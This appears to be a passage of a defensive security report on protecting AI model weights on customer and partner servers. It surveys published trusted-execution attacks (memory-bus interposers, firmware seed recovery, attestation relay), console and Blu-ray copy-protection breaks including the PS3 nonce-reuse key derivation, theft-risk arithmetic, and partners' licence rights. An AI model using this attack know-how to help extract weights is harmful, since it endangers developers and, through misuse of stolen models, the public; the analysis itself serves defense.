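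Without such a list, one compromised machine anywhere endangers every site. Keysight (2025) calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere." A leaked key belongs to a single chip, but a verifier can't tell that someone has stolen it. The machine doesn't have to belong to one of the developer's customers, though an outsider would still need a copy of the encrypted weights. A developer should therefore not leave those weights on a public file server on the assumption that nobody can decrypt them.

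Revoking the stolen key would end the danger, but someone has to discover the theft first. Discovery is difficult because a passive interposer leaves no trace in the attestation, and a thief has little reason to use the key more than once.

With a list, a stolen key is useful only against the site it came from. This helps protect customers' data, which differ from site to site, but it does much less for the weights, because every site has the same model. Giving each site a separate model key doesn't change this, since every key unlocks the same weights, so a single untrustworthy registered customer could expose them.

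### Attacks that leave the case closed

In 2026, researchers also found ways to break AMD's protection using software alone. A malicious administrator can carry out these attacks without physical access to the server.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked EPYC Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key, which the chip derives by repeatedly passing a secret root seed through a one-way function. Newer firmware gets a value from earlier in the chain, so it can calculate the older keys, but old firmware can't work backwards to the newer ones. This should prevent faulty old firmware from impersonating a repaired version.

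The scheme fails if someone gets the root seed. Shen and Qin loaded outdated firmware through the server's remote-management controller and exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly blocked writes, which allowed Shen and Qin to recover it. With the seed, they could forge attestations for any firmware version. Requiring the latest version therefore does not protect a broker when the server uses a Milan chip, so a careful developer would refuse Milan chips altogether.

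Mior, another attack on SEV-SNP, targets the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. AMD's security processor sets up this table when the server starts. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a malicious host can change the routing inside the chip so that the security processor writes to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The start-up checks still pass, but the table is never properly initialised, so the host can read and alter a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestations. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also describes Skyfall, an attack that exposes data in the same kind of virtual machine.

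Software can also use attestations insecurely. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None of them stopped an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's attestation while the client encrypted its data to a malicious machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A key broker could be deceived in the same way. Sakurai argues that with a well-designed connection, the attacker would first have to steal a private key from the protected machine, which would again require physical access.

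Chip makers can usually fix software flaws with new firmware, although the Milan case shows that a leaked root secret may still be usable after the fix. The memory-bus weakness is harder to fix because it is in the circuits.

### "Out of scope"

Both chip makers responded to TEE.fail by pointing to their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged.

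Intel later gave more detail on the limits. For software attacks, it lists protection of confidentiality and integrity, as well as protection against replay, in which an attacker reuses old data. For physical attacks, it lists partial protection of confidentiality and no protection against replay. It lists partial protection of integrity against physical attacks in one of its two modes and none in the other.

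Chuang and colleagues don't dispute that the vendors excluded these attacks, but they criticise people for deploying the technology as though it protected against them. Intel and AMD designed it for data centres whose operators can be trusted with physical security, while many applications use it to avoid trusting the operator. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) also blames "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that build on these products.

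There is a good case for the chip makers' narrower aim. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, thinks eliminating the need to trust the host is a bad goal. The Ritual engineer quotes Glaze's view that the technology exists to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. A cloud company would struggle to hand over customers' memory that it can't easily read, and being caught attacking those customers would ruin its business.

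That argument works for Amazon's or Google's own data centres, but not for a bank that holds a copy of somebody else's model. The bank would not lose customers for copying Claude or Gemini, so for a closed model on its premises, the exclusion leaves out the most important attacker, the bank itself.

### Defences and how far along they are

The direct remedy is encryption that gives a different result at each write, even for the same data. Intel's SGX did this on personal computers by mixing in a value that changed every time, but it could protect at most 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this feature from the server version to protect up to a terabyte, and has since discontinued the personal-computer version. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't fix the encryption circuits in existing processors, so these servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they run. Sakurai considers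 waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026.

In the meantime, programmers can get limited protection by mixing fresh random data into sensitive values before each write, as Intel suggests, though this uses extra memory. If they add randomness only once, an attacker can still compile the dictionary, but it will be larger.

A second kind of protection checks whether anyone has changed the contents of memory. In one mode, Intel processors store a 28-bit check value, calculated from the ciphertext and its address, with every 64 bytes of data. This catches an attacker who alters data or moves them to another address. It doesn't stop an attacker from reading traffic on the memory bus, so it would not have stopped TEE.fail. It also can't detect replay, since an old block and its old check value still match. DDRop exploits this by keeping a write from reaching memory, which leaves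 the old block and check value in place. To detect replay, the processor would have to track which version of each block is current.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs avoid the problem because their memory is inside the chip's package, but the servers' main processors need far more memory than a package holds and still use replaceable modules. The published attacks target Intel and AMD processors, so they don't directly apply to NVIDIA's Rubin racks, which use NVIDIA's own Vera processor. However, this doesn't show that Vera's memory would withstand similar attacks.

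AMD is building tamper resistance into the back of the silicon in its chips, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026). The article pictures a Versal Gen 2, which is a reconfigurable chip, not an EPYC server processor. This protection could make the inside of a chip harder to probe, but the memory bus runs outside the chip. *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, covers interposers, but only those between a processor and its separate security chip.

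A developer could also require a sealed case that wipes the server's keys when somebody opens it, as a hardware security module does. This is harder to arrange for an eight-GPU server, which needs cooling, replacement drives and servicing by Dell technicians, than for a small device that stores keys. The case would also have to keep its sensors powered while the server is unplugged. Even so, it is the only defence in this group that a developer could add to today's processors and that addresses attacks by a customer who has the server to itself.

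Most of the recent work has focused on proving where a machine is. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to it, and a verifier checks this alongside the attestation. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes the format and recommends short validity periods, because the format has no built-in way to revoke a statement. Intel's tool makes the statements valid for five years by default. If a company sold a server after a year and forgot to withdraw the endorsement, the buyer could present the server as the company's for the remaining four years.

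AMD offers registered cloud companies an attestation key that shows the machine is theirs. Sakurai's TEE Anchor extends the idea to any organisation and to several makers' chips, and its checks added about 5 milliseconds in tests. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes using a separate security chip to tie the virtual machine to a cloud's hardware. An alliance of the same name has people verify which provider controls a given processor, and the Ritual engineer found only this manual level of checking in operation.

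Attestations from Azure and AWS show that the machine belongs to that provider. According to the Ritual engineer, Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines lacked a signature showing this, although Google was reportedly working on one. The engineer could run Google's published firmware on a computer in a basement and get an attestation that looked just like one from a Google data centre.

All these proofs identify who holds the machine. That is useful to a developer when the holder is a cloud company with guarded facilities, but it adds nothing when the developer already knows that the customer holds it.

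### The technician, the administrator and the laboratory

A technician in a large cloud company's data centre can touch the servers but usually can't log in to them. TEE.fail and DDRop require both kinds of access, so the technician would have to recruit someone who controls the host's software or find a way to start the server with altered software. They would also have to get the equipment past guards and cameras and fit it to a machine that the company expects to be running. DDRop takes less time and equipment than TEE.fail. A list of registered chips helps here because it forces the attacker to work on a guarded machine instead of a second-hand one at home.

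An administrator at the cloud company who has remote but not physical access can't install an interposer, but could use an attack such as Mior if the server has a vulnerable AMD processor. Assigning physical and administrative work to different people, as AWS says it does, therefore protects better than restricting only one kind of access.

The customer's administrator is in a much better position. Where the customer both holds and runs the server, one person may have the root password, the key to the room and time to work undisturbed. A competent hardware engineer working with that administrator could carry out any of the published attacks. Where a partner runs the software, as on Google's connected servers, the customer has no ordinary login. But TDX is designed on the assumption that the host's system software may be hostile, and it doesn't measure that software, so someone with physical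 access might be able to start the server with their own. Google could make this harder by locking the start-up process or by noticing that a server has gone offline. A list of registered chips would at least force the customer to attack the installed server, where Google has some chance of noticing.

A well-funded laboratory can also attack the chips themselves. Researchers have already used carefully timed voltage disturbances to make AMD's security processor accept firmware it should have rejected. A laboratory might attack the private key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU, or the connections inside the GPU's package. Chuang and colleagues did neither, and these attacks would need rarer equipment and might destroy several expensive chips. The cheap memory-bus attack may still be the laboratory's easiest route, since a state that can buy or seize a customer's server doesn't need to open a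 GPU to get the model key.

The Ritual engineer suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep the root secrets for their processors, and that a government able to compel both a chip maker and a cloud company could combine those secrets with the cloud company's control of the server. The engineer calls the part about the chip makers speculative, but Sakurai writes that a vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A government that obtained either one could forge the attestation of a registered chip without sending anyone to the data center.

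## Game consoles and film copy protection: earlier attempts to keep secrets from the owner of the hardware

Console makers and film studios have tried for decades to keep secrets from the people who own the hardware. A developer whose model weights are stored in a customer's building has much the same problem, because an attacker can physically examine the hardware for as long as they like. Hobbyists and researchers have often published how they broke in, so many of the failures are publicly documented in detail.

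Console makers often sell the machine at a loss and earn their money on games, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), so widespread copying can threaten the whole company. Microsoft's Tony Chen said in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) that people had modified every console since the first Atari, except the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4, to play pirated games. Those two had been on sale for almost six years at the time.

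### The first Xbox: a key on an internal connection

Microsoft's first Xbox, launched in 2001, stored its operating system encrypted in an ordinary memory chip. The key was in a secret 512-byte block inside the southbridge, the chip that connects the processor to slower devices. When the console was turned on, the processor fetched this block and used the key to decrypt a small loader, which then decrypted the operating system. Microsoft put a decoy block with a false key in the memory chip and wrote the code so that the real key never reached main memory, where someone could have intercepted it.

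But the key travelled unencrypted from the southbridge to the processor. Microsoft had relied on the speed of that connection to keep people from tapping it. Andrew Huang, then a student at MIT, looked for the easiest way to extract the key. Reading it directly from the chip would have required an electron microscope, and main memory had 128 data lines to tap. The southbridge connection had only ten signals, laid out in rows on the circuit board.

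Huang soldered a home-made board to the connection, recorded the traffic and tried each run of 16 bytes as the key until one decrypted the loader. Huang (2002), in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, puts the cost at about $50 a board and three weeks of spare time. A commercial analyser for the same connection cost more than $25,000. (TEE.fail overturned a similar assumption about fast memory in 2025.)

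Every Xbox contained the same key, so when Huang found it in one console, he had the key to all of them. The key was also enough to forge software, because the console checked the decrypted loader only for a particular 32-bit number near its end. Anyone who knew the key and that number could write a loader that the console would accept.

Huang recommended digital signatures instead. A console needs only a public key to check a signature, so the private key can stay at the company. But Huang acknowledged that signatures would not stop anyone from reading the decrypted operating system as it crossed the bus. Microsoft could tolerate this because it mainly wanted to keep unapproved software off the console, whereas the developer of a closed model would need to keep the weights secret.

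The Xbox also had test points on the back of its circuit board so that the factory could find faults quickly. With a jig, an owner could use them to reprogram the memory chip without soldering. Huang suggested a protective coating, but this would have made repairs harder. An AI server that Dell's engineers have to service involves the same compromise between security and ease of repair.

A coating would not have fixed the underlying design. Papers proposing new ways to detect tampering with circuit boards often cite modchips, the add-on chips that let consoles run copied games. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) object to this in *SoK* and trace those cases to implementation errors and security architecture.

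### PlayStation 3: a mistake in the signing software

The PlayStation 3 used signatures of the kind Huang had recommended. Sony Computer Entertainment America explained in a court filing, *Plaintiff's Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2011), that the console held one key for checking signatures, while Sony kept the other and did not put it in any console or game. The console went on sale in November 2006, and its protection largely held for four years.

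In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow showed at a conference in Berlin how to calculate Sony's private key from its signatures. Sony used the same type of signature as the attestations that TEE.fail attacked, which requires a new secret random number *k* each time. According to BBC News' *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*, Sony had written its own signing software, and that software used the same number every time. Two signatures made with one *k* share the same value *r* and satisfy

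*s*₁ = *k*⁻¹(*h*₁ + *rd*) mod *n*
*s*₂ = *k*⁻¹(*h*₂ + *rd*) mod *n*

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the fingerprints of the two signed files and *d* is the private key. Subtracting one equation from the other removes *d*, which leaves

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *n*

and with *k* known, either equation gives *d*. The usual remedy now is to calculate *k* from the message and the private key by a fixed procedure, so that a faulty random-number generator can do no harm, as *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026) explains.

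George Hotz, an American hacker, built on the group's work and published the console's root key on 2 January 2011. A modified version of Sony's system software followed on 8 January and a set of signing tools on 9 January. By the time Sony went to court that week, people were already playing pirated games. On 27 January a judge ordered Hotz to stop, but the key had already been public for 25 days.

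Sony had sold more than 41 million consoles. A member of fail0verflow told BBC News that only new hardware could fix the problem. The existing consoles accepted any software signed with the key, including the genuine games their owners had bought, so Sony could not make them reject the key without also blocking those games.

The key was exposed by a fault in software that Sony ran itself, and had never been stored in a console. An AI developer could make a comparable mistake in its key broker, or in the program that signs its release policies, and expose every site at once even if every customer guarded its servers perfectly.

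### Nintendo Switch: permanent code with a flaw in it

When a processor starts, it first runs a short program called the boot ROM, which the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. All later checks depend on this program, so nobody should be able to change it, but this also means nobody can fix any flaws in it.

Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, reported a flaw in the boot ROM of the NVIDIA Tegra chip inside the Nintendo Switch. In a recovery mode meant for servicing, the boot ROM copied as much data as a computer connected by USB specified, without checking that the data would fit. An attacker could use the overflow to run their own software before the chip had blocked access to its secrets.

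NVIDIA had provided a way to make small corrections to the boot ROM, but the factory disabled it before each chip went on sale. Temkin therefore could offer no fix for devices that customers already owned. Nintendo later shipped revised consoles that were reportedly immune (Linux Today, *Nintendo Found a Way to Patch an Unpatchable Coldboot Exploit*). Its main option for older consoles was to detect modified ones and block them from online play (Engadget, *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch*, 2018).

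MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the Switch as an example and warns that owners may have to retire and replace such devices. This is easier for an AI developer than for Nintendo, because the developer's key broker can refuse a faulty type of chip the next time a server starts, and replacing a few hundred servers is expensive but possible.

### Xbox One: a break should cost more than ten games

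Microsoft designed the Xbox One, launched in 2013, on the assumption that its owner would attack it. Years earlier, Microsoft had published a list of security "laws", one of which was that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of slides that covers the Xbox, quotes this law and adds, "We aspire to do more".

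According to 3mdeb's report on a presentation by Chen, Microsoft's designers trusted only the silicon inside the console's main processor, whose features were too small to modify economically. They assumed that an attacker could read or fake everything outside it, including the hard drive, the memory and every pin of the processor. The main processor decrypted a game, then encrypted it again under a different key before putting it in memory. A separate security processor controlled start-up, checked each stage before it ran, and made each key available only during the stage that needed it.

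Microsoft also limited what an attacker could gain from a partial success. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk by the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, the keys changed between versions of the system software, so someone who broke one version still could not decrypt the next. Only the security processor's boot ROM lacked this protection, so Microsoft filled it with countermeasures such as random delays and repeated checks.

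Gaasedelen broke the boot ROM anyway and presented the attack, called Bliss, in March 2026. It briefly disturbs the chip's voltage at two exact moments. The first makes the processor skip the step that sets up memory protection, and the second corrupts a copying operation so that the processor jumps to the attacker's data, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). Gaasedelen could not see inside the chip and had to find the right moments from faint signals such as its power use. That took between 100,000 and several million restarts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*.

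Bliss lets an attacker run any software on the Xbox One and decrypt its games and firmware, and Microsoft cannot patch it. But the attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes it as impractical for widespread use.

Microsoft may therefore have met its own goal, which 3mdeb reports was to make modifying a console cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600, so that few owners would bother. The designers did not try to stop people who could afford a semiconductor laboratory. Chen described one group that bought several consoles, ground the chips down layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable the protection. This did not lead to piracy, because few players would go to that much trouble to save the price of some games.

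### DVD, Blu-ray and the limits of revocation

An AI developer's problem is more like a film studio's than a console maker's. A console maker mainly wants to stop the machine from running unapproved software, and in most cases each pirate has to modify their own console. A studio wants to keep the film itself from being copied, and once one person decrypts it, everyone else can use that copy.

The studios encrypted films on DVD with the Content Scramble System and gave each maker of licensed players a key that could unlock any disc. One careless manufacturer was enough to expose the whole catalogue, and the studios had no good way to withdraw a key from millions of players.

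The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), introduced in 2005 and later used on Blu-ray discs, added a way to revoke keys. Each disc contains a block of data that a player combines with its own keys to work out the film's key. If a player's keys leak, the organisation that runs AACS changes the block on new discs so that the leaked keys can't unlock them. AACS also has traitor tracing, which helps identify the player whose keys a pirate used to copy a film. This is somewhat like the watermark in Mistral's leaked model.

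Revoking leaked keys does not protect discs that have already been made, because the old key block is pressed into them and the leaked keys will always open them. Batori recounts in *Full AACSess* that the first unlicensed decryption tool appeared less than a year after the AACS design was published, using keys from a software player. The organisation revoked those keys, but people kept finding new ones, including in software updates and the PlayStation 3's firmware.

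For Ultra HD Blu-ray, launched in 2015, the organisation behind AACS kept the details of the system's second version secret and required stronger hardware. Playing a disc on a PC required the program PowerDVD and an Intel processor with SGX. PowerDVD handled the keys only inside SGX, and its maker, CyberLink, sent them only to machines that passed attestation. A key broker releases the key to a model in almost the same way.

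In 2022, researchers broke CyberLink's SGX-based copy protection in the way an engineer at the bank might. sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how they extracted the attestation key from a PC with a known SGX flaw and used it to sign their own attestations. They then ran CyberLink's code outside SGX, where they could inspect it. CyberLink's server accepted the attestations and sent the film keys. Batori later demonstrated an Ultra HD disc playing on an unapproved system.

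CyberLink could have refused machines without the latest security updates. But SGX updates come in updates to the BIOS, the PC's basic firmware, which many customers would never install just to watch a film. PC makers were also slow to release fixes, taking almost two months on average for six well-known flaws, according to sgx.fail. An AI developer can demand more from a few corporate customers, but it will face the same pressure to accept unpatched machines when a bank's payment system depends on a model and the server maker has not yet released the fix.

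The same researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that WireTap's discoverers attacked in 2025. Every machine in the network held the same master key inside SGX. The researchers bought an inexpensive PC with a publicly known flaw, registered it by following the normal instructions and extracted the key. With it, they could decrypt every private transaction since the current chain began.

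The network's developers stopped new registrations on 4 October 2022, eight weeks after the flaw became public. Machines that had already joined were still a risk, since each kept a sealed copy of the master key on its disk, which its owner could attack offline at any later time. The developers started work on replacing the key, which would protect future transactions but not past ones.

An AI developer whose software saved the model key to a server's disk would take the same risk. The customer could unplug the server and keep it until somebody published an attack on its processor. This is a stronger reason to keep the key only in memory than any problem with clocks or leases.

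Relying on one hardware feature also hurts honest customers. Intel dropped SGX from its PC processors starting with the 11th generation, so PCs with those chips cannot play Ultra HD discs.

### What a break costs and what it earns

Microsoft's ten-game rule can be written more generally. Suppose a thief has a chance *q* of success, would gain *V* from it, must spend *C* on the attempt, and has a chance *d* of being caught and losing *L*. The attempt pays if

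*qV* > *C* + *dL*

A successful attack is worth a few hundred dollars to a console owner (*V*), so a designer can deter it by raising the cost of the attack (*C*) to $600. The equipment for TEE.fail cost up to $1,000, so a server processor might pass Microsoft's test for a games console.

It would fail any sensible test for a frontier model. If the weights were worth $50 million to a thief and the chance of success were only 10 percent, the attempt would be worth $5 million on average. These figures are invented, but with similar ones, the cost of an interposer would be negligible and even a few engineers' salaries would matter little. A developer would have to make *C* thousands of times larger, which no product on the market promises, or rely on *dL*.

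For a bank, *dL* is large. A bank that stole a model would face lawsuits, possibly prosecutions, and the loss of a service it depends on, all for a model it could use legally. As at Amazon, the threat of these losses restrains the company better than it restrains a disloyal employee or a foreign spy.

The difficulty of repeating an attack matters much less for model weights than for consoles. The Bliss attack is a minor problem for Microsoft as long as each owner must carry out a delicate procedure at home. If a similarly difficult attack on a server succeeded once, the thief could copy the weights as often as they liked.

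### How far the comparison holds

The people who broke consoles often wanted something other than free games. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* argues that Microsoft gave three groups a reason to attack the same system by using it to keep out Linux, unlicensed software and copied games. A member of fail0verflow told BBC News that the PlayStation 3 became "a valid target" when Sony removed the option to install Linux. Few hobbyists will ever get near a server with Claude on it, but developers could still give customers one less reason to want a copy of a model by letting them retrain it on their own data.

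Developers also know where the servers that run their models are. Sony could not inspect consoles in 41 million homes, but a developer can choose its customers, write inspections into the contract and notice if a server goes missing. However, an attacker can buy the same type of processor second-hand, practise on it for a year without breaking any contract, and attack the customer's server only when the method works.

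A large model's weights are somewhat harder to steal than a console key because of their size. An Xbox key is 16 bytes long, while the weights can fill a terabyte, and sending that much data out of a cloud company's network might set off an alarm. Size does not help on a customer's premises, where a thief needs only the model key, which is also short.

The developer's best argument is that a model needs protection for less time than a console does. A console has to stay secure for as long as people buy games for it, perhaps ten years. A frontier model loses much of its commercial value when a better one appears, often within a year, and a thief who steals one version does not get the next. Protection that held for even two years would preserve most of what a developer earns from a model. It would do less to prevent misuse, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still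 do so after it is out of date.

But the Xbox One had no known break when it went on sale, whereas researchers have already published cheap attacks on the processors that would protect the weights. The console record also leaves out breaks that nobody announced. Hotz and Gaasedelen wanted people to know what they had done, but someone who stole a model to use or sell would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

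### Twenty sites and two hundred

Because a single extraction is enough, the number of sites matters as much as the security of each. If every site has a chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year, it has a chance 1 − *p* of keeping them. If the sites are independent, the chance that all *n* of them keep the weights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This example assumes *p* is 0.5 percent, or one theft per site every 200 years on average, because nobody has the data for a real estimate.

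| Sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | about 10% | about 26% |
| 200 | about 63% | about 95% |

Each customer could reasonably call its own risk negligible, but a developer with 200 such customers will probably suffer a loss. To bring the yearly risk across 200 sites back down to 10 percent, the developer would have to cut *p* to about 0.05 percent, making each site roughly ten times as safe as before.

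In practice, some sites are riskier than others, so the developer can reduce the chance of theft by choosing its customers carefully. Suppose 199 sites each have a 0.1 percent yearly risk of theft and one badly run site has a 20 percent risk. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 34 percent. If the developer refuses the customer with the badly run site, it falls to about 18 percent. Refusing the riskiest customer can reduce the overall risk more than improving security at every other site.

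The sites' risks are also linked, as the consoles showed, because the sites share processors, firmware and the developer's own software. One newly published attack can therefore raise the risk everywhere on the same day. Suppose each site's annual risk of theft is normally 0.5 percent, but each year there is a 5 percent chance of an attack so easy that it raises that risk to 10 percent until the developer reacts, which takes the rest of the year. For 20 sites, the possibility of such an attack raises the overall annual chance of at least one theft from about 10 to about 13 percent. In a year when the attack does appear, the chance is about 88 percent. A developer that could shut down every affected server within days would avoid most of the extra risk, but an air-gapped site might not receive the order until the next courier arrives.

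## What contracts entitle hosting partners to: Microsoft and OpenAI, and other agreements

A host doesn't need to attack a server to get a model that its contract entitles it to. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and has a licence to the technology behind them, so OpenAI might break the contract if it refused Microsoft the key to decrypt them. Other partners seem to have narrower rights. What encryption can usefully prevent depends on how far a partner's rights extend.

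### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

A licence is essentially the owner's promise not to sue. It doesn't oblige the owner to hand anything over, so a partner that wants the model files also needs a right of access. Microsoft has long claimed both. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models and infrastructure, in products such as the Copilot assistant, under a contract that ran to 2030.

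Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published a summary. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now last through 2032 and include models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people can. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, a panel of independent experts must verify the claim.

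Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. "Research" means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, and includes models meant only for internal use. It excludes model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and OpenAI confirms that Microsoft keeps its rights to these.

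Microsoft's rights therefore cover the weights, apparently until 2032 for the models OpenAI releases. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would lose its rights to the training methods and to OpenAI's unreleased models that year, but it could keep using the weights of released models for another four years.

OpenAI's summary does not list what Microsoft may do with the weights, but one clause strongly suggests that Microsoft may build its own models with OpenAI's technology. If Microsoft uses that technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power. These limits would be pointless if Microsoft could not build such models. They were set well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Microsoft's right to the fine-tuning code supports the same reading, since that code is useful mainly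 for retraining a model.

Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights were exclusive until AGI, and OpenAI could sell API access to its models (access for other companies' software) only on Azure. OpenAI then made a deal with Amazon. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. Microsoft insisted in a joint statement with OpenAI that it kept its "exclusive license and access" to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products.

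Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive on 27 April 2026, though it still runs through 2032, and OpenAI can now serve all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's products must ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. PPC Land points out that OpenAI can now grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft.

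This change affects the security of the weights as well as competition, because every new cloud company that receives the weights adds staff and buildings that OpenAI has to trust. Under the October terms, AWS probably could not have offered OpenAI's models in its AI Factories, as it now does.

In April, the companies did not mention weights, research methods or the limits on computing power. They described the new agreement as an amendment, so the older terms on these points probably still apply. The end date for the research rights is less certain, because the companies removed AGI from the revenue-sharing terms. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft through 2030 regardless of its technological progress. The companies do not appear to have revised the agreement since.

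### Amazon, Google and Claude

Amazon's published rights to Claude are narrower than Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models. The best account of them, the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), describes a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in Amazon's services and a long-term commitment by Anthropic to offer its models on Bedrock. Amazon said its engineers would use Claude through Bedrock to improve existing applications and build new ones.

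That is permission to use a running model, and nothing in the description requires Anthropic to give Amazon's engineers the weights. But the weights still have to reach Amazon's machines, because AWS operates the software that runs Claude on Bedrock. The regulator removed several passages at the companies' request, including some about Amazon's other rights, so the full contract may allow more.

Amazon could also try to obtain everything lawfully by buying Anthropic, since an owner would not need a licence. According to Tech Monitor, Anthropic must notify Amazon first of a possible change of control, and Amazon then has a set time to make a counteroffer. In October 2026, though, Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing with a share structure that makes a takeover difficult. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly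 strategic partners. The structure gives the founders just over half the votes on ordinary matters and lets a trust choose most of the board.

The contracts filed with Anthropic's prospectus are mainly about money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists 33 exhibits, which include financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, but no document identified as a licence to Claude. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, as US rules permit for confidential details that are not material to investors.

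Google sells access to Claude through its Vertex AI service, so it must at least have the right to run the model for its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over internal documents. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, which in the report includes models, training methods and source code.

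"Multiple" must mean at least two of the three partnerships, so even if Microsoft's was one of them, Amazon, Google or both had some access to Anthropic's core technology. The staff anonymised their findings, so it is impossible to tell which company had access or whether it extended to weights. Their evidence ends in September 2024, and the contracts may have changed since.

The FTC's documents show why the cloud companies wanted such access. One regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. One respondent called employees embedded at the partner company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Encrypting the weights does not prevent an embedded engineer from learning how a model works and using that knowledge at their own company.

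At least one contract also required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. Google seems to keep its most valuable Gemini models off customers' premises. A developer bound by such a clause cannot take a similar precaution with its partner, because it has to hand over the newest weights on launch day.

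### Apple and Gemini

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. They said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's protected server system. Google's cloud hosts part of that system, so Google can be both the developer and the host, with Apple's software running on Google's machines.

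The Information has reported that Apple has full access to Gemini in Apple's own data centres and is allowed to train smaller models from it, including some small enough to run on a phone. If so, Apple's rights are unusually broad. Even if Gemini itself were perfectly secure, Apple could put some of its abilities on millions of phones with Google's permission. A phone-sized model is much weaker than the original, which limits what Google would lose if someone extracted it.

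### What a licence can allow

The published terms are clearest about the right to run a model and give much less detail on what a partner may make from it or keep. The table's Microsoft entries come from the October 2025 and April 2026 statements, and its Amazon entries come from the CMA's redacted decision.

| Right | Microsoft and OpenAI's models | Amazon and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| To run the model | Yes, through 2032 | Yes, in Amazon's services and on Bedrock |
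| To modify it | Implied by the rights to weights and fine-tuning code | Not described |
| To distil it into a smaller model | Not mentioned, though Microsoft may apparently build models with OpenAI's technology | Not described |
| To keep copies after the licence ends | Not mentioned | Not described |
| The developer's right to audit the partner | Not mentioned | Not described |
| To continue if the developer goes bankrupt | Not mentioned, though Microsoft's chief executive has claimed it | Not described |

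Running a model requires the least access. The broker can release the key to one approved program that answers requests and has no function for exporting the weights, so the partner's engineers never need to see them.

Modifying a model means changing its weights, usually by training it further on new examples. The partner could do this inside a TEE with an approved training program and keep the resulting weights encrypted. But engineers who do serious research on a model want to inspect the weights, try unusual methods and write new code every day. Needing the developer's approval for each change would slow this work greatly, so in practice a broad right to modify tends to require readable weights.

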